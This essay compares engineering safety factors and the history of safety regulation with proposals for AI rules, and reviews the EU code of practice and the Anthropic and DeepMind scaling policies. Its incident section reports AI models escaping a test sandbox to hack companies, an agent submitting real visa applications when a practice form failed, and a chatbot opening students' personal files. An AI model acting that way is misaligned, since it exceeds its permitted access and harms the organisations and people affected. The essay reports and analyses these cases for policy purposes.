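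The two sides also agree more than their lists suggest. Zipay and colleagues write that nobody can fully anticipate every load an aircraft will meet, and that the safety factor provides strength for the unanticipated ones. The two sides still disagree about whether it helps when a structure fails in a way its designers didn't consider.

### Tacoma Narrows

On November 7, 1940, four months after it opened, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Griggs (2022) recounts in *STRUCTURE* magazine that the deck first rose and fell in waves 38 times a minute. Around 10 a.m. it began twisting 12 times a minute instead, tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water.

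A federal board of three prominent engineers investigated and concluded that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in such designs. A static force is a steady push. The wind's steady push rises with the square of its speed, so a bridge designed for a severe storm has a lot of strength to spare at 42 miles per hour.

Engineers still disagree about the details, but the usual explanation is *torsional flutter*. WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state's transportation department, describes how the twisting of the deck changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow made the deck twist further. In a simple model, the size of the twist after time *t* is

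*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ e^((*w* − *d*)*t*)

where *A*₀ is the size at the start, *w* is the rate at which the wind builds the motion up, and *d* is the rate at which the bridge damps it down. If *d* is larger, the twisting dies away. If *w* is larger, it grows. The strength of the steel doesn't appear in the equation.

If the twist grew by 10% with each cycle, at 12 cycles a minute, it would double about every seven cycles, or 36 seconds. A deck that could withstand twice as much twisting would then last only about 36 seconds longer. The real twisting went on for about an hour, so it didn't keep growing like this. A stronger deck might therefore have gained more than that, but strength alone wouldn't have stopped the motion.

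The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has a different shape. It has open trusses 33 feet deep instead of the first bridge's solid girders, which were 8 feet deep, and grates in its deck let the wind through. These changes stiffen the deck and reduce the wind's effect on it.

A stricter regulator might not have caught the problem. The board found that the two federal agencies behind the project had been "entirely justified" in trusting such experienced designers. If the agencies had demanded a larger factor of safety against the usual static forces, the bridge would have been stronger but might still have been unstable.

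Reading about old accidents might have helped more. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a history of suspension bridges that wind had damaged or destroyed. The most recent major collapse in his history was in 1889. Finch wrote that engineers had simply forgotten these failures.

### The Comet

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It flew about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to withstand a greater difference between the pressure inside and outside. This difference, which engineers called *P*, was about 8.25 pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than usual.

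British rules required a cabin that could hold 2*P* without breaking, and a test to 1.33*P*. De Havilland designed for 2.5*P* and tested sections of the cabin to 2*P*. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that the company did this to protect against burst windows and doors, and against fatigue. It believed that a cabin that survived 2*P* undamaged wouldn't fail from fatigue in service, and the regulator agreed. De Havilland was therefore using a margin on strength to cover a failure mode that nobody understood well, much as advocates want AI developers to do.

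In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. One had made 1,290 pressurized flights and the other 900, although de Havilland had expected a Comet's cabin to last about 10,000. Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after about 3,060 real and simulated flights.

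De Havilland had calculated an average stress near the window corners of 28,000 pounds per square inch, less than half the 65,000 that would break the metal. Later measurements suggested the stress was about 43,000 at the very edge. That still left a safety factor of about 1.5 against breaking on a single flight, but it didn't protect the cabin against fatigue over many flights.

De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue in 1953, and it survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. The result was badly misleading because the company had already raised the pressure in that section to 2*P* to test the safety margin, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. As the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains, this made the corners more resistant to fatigue than those on the Comets that carried passengers, none of which had been through the same test. In 1956 British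 rules began to require manufacturers to test for fatigue on a cabin they hadn't already used for strength tests.

With a larger margin, the cabins would have lasted longer before failing, because thicker metal is under less stress. In June 1953, the regulator suggested that door frames, window frames and some other parts might need to withstand 3*P* to resist fatigue. If the number of flights a cabin survives is proportional to 1 / stress⁵, a plausible rough rule for aluminum, going from 2.5*P* to 3*P* would multiply its life by about 2.5, from around 1,000 flights to 2,500. Reaching 10,000 flights would take a design strength of about 4*P*.

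So more strength would have delayed the accidents, and enough of it might have prevented them. But de Havilland had no reason to choose 4*P* while it believed that a test to 2*P* was enough to guard against fatigue. Rounder windows, like those on modern aircraft, reduce the stress at the corners with much less extra metal.

### A safety factor of three

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report.

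Gas had partly eroded O-rings on earlier shuttle flights, in one case through a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, objected that the designers hadn't intended the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under traffic, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

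The officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was based on fitting a curve to data instead of understanding the cause. Some data points were twice as high as the curve. If the model predicted erosion to a third of the radius, the real erosion might reach two-thirds, which would cut the claimed factor from 3 to 1.5. Feynman found similar uncertainty in other parts of the model.

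A more accurate model of erosion wouldn't have been enough, because cold was also a danger. An O-ring has to spring outward to fill the gap as the joint opens, and cold rubber responds too slowly. According to Nautilus' *How Richard Feynman Found the Root of the Challenger Disaster*, temperatures fell into the 20s Fahrenheit on the morning of the launch, and engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned NASA about the cold the day before. A cold ring could let gas through with no erosion at all, so even a safety factor of ten on the depth of erosion wouldn't have protected against this failure.

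Feynman also described how a safety factor had shrunk in the shuttle's main engines. NASA's rule was to use a part for only half as long as two samples had run without failing, a factor of 2 on time. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Officials defended the decision by redefining failure as a complete break, which kept a margin on paper. Under the FAA's definition, a crack was already a failure, so the factor had fallen to 1 at most.

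### Unknown amounts and unknown failure modes

A designer can be wrong about how large a load will be, or wrong about how the structure might fail. Safety factors are good at dealing with the first mistake. Suppose a structure has a factor of safety *n*, and unforeseen causes multiply its load by *a* and its strength by *b*. It stands as long as

*a* / *b* < *n*

If the load is 30% higher than expected and the strength is 20% lower, a structure needs a safety factor of at least 1.3 / 0.8, or about 1.63, to survive. One with a factor of 1.5 fails, but one with a factor of 2 survives. The designer doesn't need to know the causes, because heavy snow, rotten wood and an arithmetic error all use up the same margin.

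Hansson is therefore right that a safety factor can protect against unknown failure mechanisms, but only if those mechanisms act through the quantity that has the margin. Flutter depended on the balance between *w* and *d*, so spare strength was mostly irrelevant. Fatigue did depend on stress, but engineers couldn't have worked out a large enough margin from the strength requirement. Whether a cold O-ring sealed depended on temperature, but NASA's supposed margin was on erosion.

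Not knowing what dangers AI poses therefore isn't enough to justify a large margin. An advocate also has to name the quantity the margin applies to and give some reason to think that unforeseen dangers depend on it. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train a model would help against an unforeseen danger only if that danger grows with computing power.

### When extra strength helps anyway

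Defenders of the analogy can answer that extra strength has often saved structures from problems their designers never imagined. In 1878, engineers building the Brooklyn Bridge discovered that a contractor had been supplying defective wire for the cables. The chief engineer, Washington Roebling, had planned for cables about six times as strong as necessary, so he left the bad wire in place and had the contractor add some good wire. Roebling hadn't planned for fraud, but the extra cable strength protected the bridge because the fraud weakened the cables. The airliners that survived loads beyond their limits are similar cases.

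Tacoma Narrows is a better reply, because a cautious design might have protected the bridge against an unknown failure mode. Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state, first proposed a stiffening truss 25 feet deep. The consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced it with cheaper girders 8 feet deep. WSDOT reports that leading bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think a bridge built to it would still be standing. Bridge designers in the 1930s paid little attention to the kind of wind-driven motion that destroyed the bridge, so the deeper truss would have protected against a danger Eldridge probably didn't have in mind.

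However, the truss would have worked because it was stiff, like the trusses on earlier bridges that had survived. Galambos, a civil engineer, writes that safety factors evolved partly from the successes and failures of past structures. A traditional design can therefore protect against dangers nobody has identified, as long as the new structure is similar to the old ones. Moisseiff's bridge was much lighter and narrower for its length than earlier bridges, so their record was a poor guide to whether it would stand.

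Othmar Ammann, a bridge designer who sat on the federal board, wrote that when a structure enters "new fields of magnitude," neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, and that engineers must accept the resulting failures as "a price for human progress." Accepting failure was easier in this case because the collapse killed only a dog. People who expect AI's worst failures to be irreversible can agree with Ammann about novelty and still have a reason to reject his view that such failures must be accepted.

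It is also hard to tell how often spare strength prevents disasters of this kind. The known rescues are anecdotes, and nobody has counted the comparable structures that failed despite a generous factor. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argue that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest risk to public safety, and that too much attention to partial safety factors hides this. If they are right, raising a factor slightly would do little about the worst mistakes, although a large reserve might compensate for some of them, as it did in Brooklyn.

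Engineers have other ways to prepare for failures they can't predict. Boeing designed the 707, which followed the Comet, so that if one important part failed, other parts could carry its load, and included features to stop cracks from spreading. Rules for airliners now require *damage tolerance*, which means an aircraft must stay safe with certain kinds of damage until the next inspection. This protects passengers even if nobody knows what started a crack, but inspectors still need to know where to look.

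Another protection is to treat unexpected behavior as a failure until someone can explain it. The deck at Tacoma Narrows had been moving up and down since construction, and the shuttle's O-rings had eroded on several flights before Challenger. Engineers could have stopped traffic or launches without understanding flutter or how cold affects rubber. This approach would have helped less with the Comet, whose cabins gave no clear warning in service before they burst.

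## Did strict rules come before or after the accidents?

British regulators began requiring fatigue tests on unused cabins only after two Comet airliners had broken up. Critics of strict AI regulation say that good engineering rules usually come about this way, when people build something, see it fail, and write down what they learned as a rule. If so, nobody can write good rules for a technology that hasn't failed much yet.

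The histories of boilers, electricity and aviation partly support this. In all three, people died before a government set binding rules. But the delay ranged from a few years to about seventy, and ignorance wasn't always the reason.

### Boilers

Robert Fulton's steamboat Clermont started running on the Hudson in 1807. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, about ten weeks after all four boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. The federal Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions from 1816 to 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people.

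The 1838 law didn't work well. It required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe but didn't define "safe," and it required "suitable" lifeboats. Local judges chose the inspectors, but most people who understood boilers were disqualified because they had money in the business. One inspector could pass a boat that another would have rejected.

In 1852, a month after a fire on the Henry Clay killed at least 70 people, Congress passed a much more specific law. It listed the materials a boiler could contain, required licenses for pilots and engineers, and made inspectors test each boiler with water at 1.5 times its working pressure. Deaths from explosions fell, but enforcement was still patchy. In 1865 the Sultana, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

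Congress had better information in 1838 than it used in the first law. The Treasury had paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded, and its researchers burst several on purpose. In 1837 they proposed detailed rules for building and inspecting boilers, but Congress left most of them out. Critics can fairly point out that the first law was vague and that the better one came after 14 more years of accidents, but deliberate experiments had already supplied much of the knowledge that critics expect to come from accidents.

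Factory boilers went unregulated for longer. The United States had about 1,900 stationary steam engines in 1838, but no state had a full set of rules for building boilers until Massachusetts wrote one in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. North America had at least 10,000 boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910, according to a widely repeated count.

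In the meantime, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, though an owner could avoid inspection by not buying a policy. After Massachusetts acted, other states started writing their own rules, and manufacturers faced having to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers therefore had a committee of engineers, boilermakers, steelmakers and insurers draft a common code, which it adopted in 1914 and published in 1915. The code became binding as states and cities adopted it.

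### Electricity

Insurers wrote the first safety rules for electric lighting almost immediately. American cities and mills began installing arc lamps around 1880, and the lamps and their badly insulated wires soon started fires. In 1881, a year before Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters set conditions for insuring buildings with electric light. Hardly anyone understood the technology yet, but the conditions included a safety margin, which required wires to be able to carry 50% more current than the lamps needed.

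The insurers' rules did little to protect people outside the buildings. New York State passed a law in 1884 requiring companies in its largest cities to bury their overhead wires, but many companies ignored it and the city didn't enforce it. In October 1889, a live wire killed a lineman named John Feeks above a Manhattan street, in front of a large crowd. City workers began cutting down dangerous wires that December, five years after the law passed, which left some streets dark for a time.

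Fire insurers also funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because nobody else was testing whether new devices would burn buildings down, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026). By then several organizations had published conflicting wiring rules. In 1897, insurers, electrical companies, engineers and architects agreed on a single set, the first National Electrical Code, which cities then began to adopt.

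Neely concludes that markets build the safety record first and regulation then codifies what works. That describes house fires well, because insurers had to pay for them, but not electric shock. The code didn't mention ground-fault protection until 1968, partly because the devices had to be invented first. An AI developer's insurer would likewise have a reason to prevent only the harms its policy covers.

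### Aviation

The US Post Office began flying mail in 1918, and more than 30 of its pilots died over the next eight years. Anyone could build a plane and sell rides in it without a federal license. Manufacturers and would-be airlines wanted federal rules because they thought the public wouldn't fly without them. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and write traffic rules. The department issued its first certificates in 1927.

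The act didn't make flying safe quickly. The 51 fatal commercial crashes of 1929 came three years after it. Regulators also failed to keep up with the growth in traffic. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying where controllers didn't keep aircraft apart, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. Congress then paid for more radar and controllers. In the spring of 1958, two airliners collided with military jets in separate accidents, and Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which put military and civilian traffic under one new agency, now the FAA.

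Jet airliners got their own rules earlier in their development. US regulators issued special performance requirements for turbine-powered airliners in 1957, a year before Pan Am began flying the Boeing 707. The regulators could draw on three decades of rules for propeller aircraft and the findings from the Comet crashes.

| Technology | Early wide use | First binding rules | Wait | Who wrote them |
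| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboat boilers | 1810s | 1838; specific rules in 1852 | About 25 to 40 years | Congress |
| Factory boilers | 1830s | 1907, in Massachusetts | About 70 years | A state board |
| Electric wiring | About 1880 | 1881 for insured buildings in New York; national code in 1897 | 1 to 17 years | Insurers, later with engineers and industry |
| Aircraft | About 1918 | 1926 | 8 years | Congress and the Commerce Department |
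| US jet airliners | 1958 | 1957 | None | Federal aviation regulators |

### Did the rules slow the industries down?

All of these industries kept growing except steamboats, which declined after the 1850s, mainly because of railroads. US airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 400,000 in 1930. The share of American homes with electricity rose from less than a tenth in 1907 to about two-thirds in 1930. These figures show that an industry can grow quickly under binding rules, but not whether it would have grown faster without them.

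Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows the risk of strict rules. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, some of which had already caused deaths. But the low speed limits still applied when much lighter gasoline cars appeared in the 1880s, and Parliament didn't lift them until 1896. Many commentators blame the law for Britain's late start in making cars, though France and Germany had other advantages too. Critics of strict regulation fear rules like this one, which treated a one-ton car like a 14-ton engine.

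Eguiluz and colleagues claim that strict rules made flying safer. As evidence, they write that a passenger in the US or Canada in 1959 had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and that the odds in the US and EU are now about 1 in 29 million. The risk fell more than a thousandfold. However, the FAA and the American jet airliner both date from 1958, and jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced. A comparison that starts in 1959 therefore can't separate the effect of the regulator from the effect of the engines.

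The choice of industries also matters. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) covers commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet, and the internet developed under much lighter rules than aviation did.

### LeCun's 1925 comparison

The best-known source of the critics' argument is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before starting his own company. He has made the argument in at least three ways.

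At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him as adding that turbojets hadn't been invented yet and later became extremely reliable.

The version about regulation comes from a Financial Times interview that October. According to the newspaper's paraphrase, which Today in the Markets reproduces, LeCun said that regulating leading-edge AI models now would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925. Gizmodo reported that he also compared such regulation to governments hindering the early internet.

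Yann LeCun's remark about 1925 concerns research rather than law. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he was replying to a departing OpenAI researcher who had said that people needed to learn how to control ultra-intelligent AI. LeCun compared this to someone saying in 1925 that "we urgently need to figure out how to control aircrafts" that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. In the full post, reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he writes that safe jets took "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements" and that there was no magical recipe.

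LeCun gets some of the history slightly wrong. He wrote that no aircraft had yet crossed the Atlantic nonstop, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown had done it in 1919. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, although nobody ran one until 1937. LeCun's main point is still right, because an official in 1925 couldn't have written a useful fatigue test for a pressurized jet cabin.

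But 1925 is a poor choice of year for an argument against regulation, because the United States began regulating aircraft in 1926 and several European countries already required airworthiness certificates. These governments wrote rules for the fabric-covered biplanes then in use, and later governments added rules for jets when manufacturers built them. The "iterative refinements" that LeCun credited included government accident investigations and the rules that resulted from them.

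His comparison therefore works best against laws for machines that nobody has built, such as a detailed technical standard for superintelligence. The Financial Times reported it as an argument against rules for the leading models of the day, where it works much less well. Those models exist, and since 2023 they have become capable enough to break into companies' computers without anyone asking them to.

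LeCun hasn't changed his mind about the danger. He told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). But at a press conference in Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets *if* people set proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He was arguing against slowing AI down and didn't say that governments should set the standards, but an advocate of regulation could accept his statement as it stands.

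### When learning from accidents works

The main reply to the critics is that an industry can learn from its accidents only if the early ones are survivable and visible.

Boiler explosions killed thousands of people, but each one destroyed only a boat or a factory, and engineers elsewhere could build the next boiler differently. Many advocates of strict AI regulation expect the worst AI failures to be different, because a system that escapes human control might leave no one able to write the next rule. AI's accidents so far have been mild, as critics can point out, but that is reassuring only if severe ones arrive later and gradually enough for people to use what they learned.

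Early accidents in older industries were also hard to hide. Newspapers across the country covered the Moselle, and a crowd watched Feeks die. When an AI agent does something it shouldn't, the only trace is often in the developer's own logs.

Waiting for accidents also gives a technology time to become entrenched. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge. In this dilemma, people can't foresee a technology's harms early on, and by the time the harms are obvious, changing the technology has become slow and expensive. New York's overhead wires are a small example. Burying them in 1880 would have meant digging trenches for a few companies, but by 1889 the city had to tear down a network that lit its streets.

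### AI's incident record

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models away from real systems. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then looked for similar incidents and found some they had not previously discovered or disclosed. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), the AI auditor Anna August writes that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

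Companies were often slow to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and that the company waited a month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and the public heard about it almost two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked Google for comment.

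In another, almost farcical incident, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

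OpenAI responded partly by pausing some of its training for about two weeks in August, and it stopped training and testing its most capable models again in late September. These pauses resemble the grounding of the Boeing 787, except that aviation regulators ordered that grounding and decided when it ended, while OpenAI made both decisions itself. In September, OpenAI also published a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

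Nobody has a reliable count of AI failures. Entries in the AI Incident Database, as listed on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, were numbered up to 1,697 by September 2026, but that entry concerns a California police officer who used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it reflects what journalists have noticed more than how often AI systems fail.

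### Must anyone report a near miss?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In late 2026, hardly any AI developer had a clear legal duty to report one.

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below their threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, policy brief, September 2026). State senator Scott Wiener called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the California law, asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

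The EU's position is less clear. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover a break-in that injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

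The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer writes that the task force then put a defense official in charge of designing a disclosure process, while three federal agencies published voluntary practices.

Smaller organizations may not keep records. Anna August audited a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions and found that it had been opening students' personal files. The engineers fixed it and wrote nothing down, because no rule required it.

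Aviation offers a strong argument for changing this. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early because the approach instructions were ambiguous. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting such events. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

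Near misses are useful because there are many more of them than disasters. Suppose AI agents escape from tests 50 times a year, and one escape in 500 does serious harm. A regulator who hears only about serious harm will wait ten years, on average, for the first report, while one who hears about every escape will get about one report a week and around 500 before the first disaster. The extra reports help only if the disaster has the same causes as the near misses.

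GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, including those during training, testing and internal use, and trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases. The volume seems manageable, since NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year. But those come from many thousands of pilots, mechanics and controllers, who can report a problem without their employer's permission. Most reports about frontier AI would come from a handful of companies describing their own mistakes, which makes independent investigations more important than in aviation.

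## What would a safety margin in an AI rule consist of?

A safety margin has to be in place before something goes wrong, while incident reports help regulators afterwards. Aircraft rules specify a load, a capacity and a way to test the capacity against the load. An AI rule with the same kind of margin would need its own version of all three.

AI developers and EU officials have mostly treated a model's capability as the load. The capacity is the highest level of capability that the developer's safeguards can handle. Safeguards include filters that block questions about nerve agents, and security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Filters that are adequate for a model with textbook knowledge of chemistry may be too weak for one that can coach a beginner through every step. The test is a capability evaluation,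 a set of tasks meant to show whether the model could cause serious harm. The margin is the gap between the capability the evaluation finds and the highest level the safeguards can handle.

A safety margin for AI is hard to measure because both a model's capability and the level at which it becomes dangerous are imprecise. Engineers measure the load on a wing and its strength in the same unit, but capability has no agreed unit. Boeing found out where the 777's wing breaks by loading one until it broke. Nobody will let a model help with a real chemical attack to see where the safeguards fail, so developers rely on expert judgment about which level of capability is dangerous.

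### What the EU's code requires

The EU has come closest to putting an explicit safety margin into a rule. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The experts who led the drafting said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

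Measure 4.1 of the code sets out what a company must do for each "systemic risk," roughly a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models:

1. Define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model hasn't reached.
2. Explain how the tiers determine whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that choice.
3. Apply these criteria to the model with a safety margin.

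For chemical weapons, a company might define one tier as models that can explain published chemistry and the next as models that can guide a student through making a known weapon. It might then accept models in the higher tier only with much stronger filters.

The code requires the margin to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" but sets no number for it. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have been wrong, for example because the evaluators failed to draw out everything the model could do (under-elicitation). People, or the model itself, may get around the safeguards.

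This is a sensible list, and it resembles Hansson's list of what a safety factor compensates for. The first two allowances even combine in the same way as unforeseen loads on a structure. If the test understates capability by a factor *u*, and later improvements multiply capability by *g*, the model stays below the dangerous level as long as

dangerous level / measured capability > *u* × *g*

But a company can follow the code without having a number for this formula. The European Commission accepts risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical," which can't be multiplied by 1.5. The company also chooses its own tiers, which is a bit like Airbus choosing the limit load for its own aircraft.

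The margin does have some force. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must deal with it before proceeding. Before release, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, describes its margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An official can therefore question a weak margin, but has no standard figure to compare it with.

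### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did set a numerical margin (Anthropic, 2023). It measured the margin in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without improved methods. If a better method halves the computing power needed, a model trained with 100 units of computing power counts as 200.

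The company promised to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous without stronger safeguards. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause training.

Suppose a test triggers at 100 units, so the dangerous level is 600. A model that reaches 99 units doesn't trigger it and could grow to 396 before the next test. If the company stopped then, the remaining safety factor would be 600 / 396, or about 1.5. This happens to match an airliner's factor of safety, but the margin was meant to let training continue safely while staff ran the evaluations. It left little room for a mistake in the tests.

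The tests didn't measure effective compute. To see whether a model could operate without human help, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the alarm. Anthropic called this threshold conservative and said it implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting half the tasks to a factor of six.

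Five tasks is also a very small sample. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, pointed out that a model able to do more than half of all such tasks could easily pass only two of the five. If it could do 60% of them, it would pass two or fewer about 32% of the time, and the alarm wouldn't go off.

A year after adopting the buffer, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold gap. It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic ways to improve answers, such as asking the model to reason step by step, out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The company thought it could manage without a precise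 buffer while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) therefore dropped the factor of six. It kept fourfold growth in effective compute as a trigger for full testing, but lengthened the interval from three months to six because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their methods. The company now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, with some headroom for later improvements, which it said were very difficult to estimate.

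If Anthropic couldn't make that argument, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This default may have been more useful than the number it replaced. In May 2025 the company applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model had reached a threshold for weapons-related help, because it couldn't rule that out. The FAA similarly tells manufacturers to build in "extra conservatism" when they can't confirm an assumption.

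The default depends on who decides whether the argument is good enough. Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, made that decision. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued that strong outside audits would be a more ambitious check. By February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

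### Why Anthropic stopped promising a margin alone

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) went further and stopped listing specific safeguards for each capability level of future models. It recommends, as an industry-wide standard, that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

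Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

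The new policy still contains a number, but it defines a threshold, not a margin. One test for automated research is whether the speed of AI progress has doubled or the company expects it to double. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth a year. In February, Anthropic defined the threshold by comparison with progress from 2018 to 2024. It revised the definition in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

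The retreat from a fixed margin supports advocates of regulation who want one rule to bind every developer. Airbus can't gain an advantage over Boeing by selling a wing with a safety factor of 1.3, because the same rule binds both. An AI developer that keeps a voluntary margin may fall behind one that doesn't, and Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers. A critic can reply that this position is convenient for a company that is weakening its own promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments companies won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

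Even if a law required everyone to keep a sixfold buffer, an inspector would have no reliable way to tell it from a threefold one.

### Google DeepMind's alarm

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases its safety margin on the time until its next tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which models could pose serious risks without stronger safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to run evaluations each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The February 2025 version describes an "alert threshold" for identifying when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

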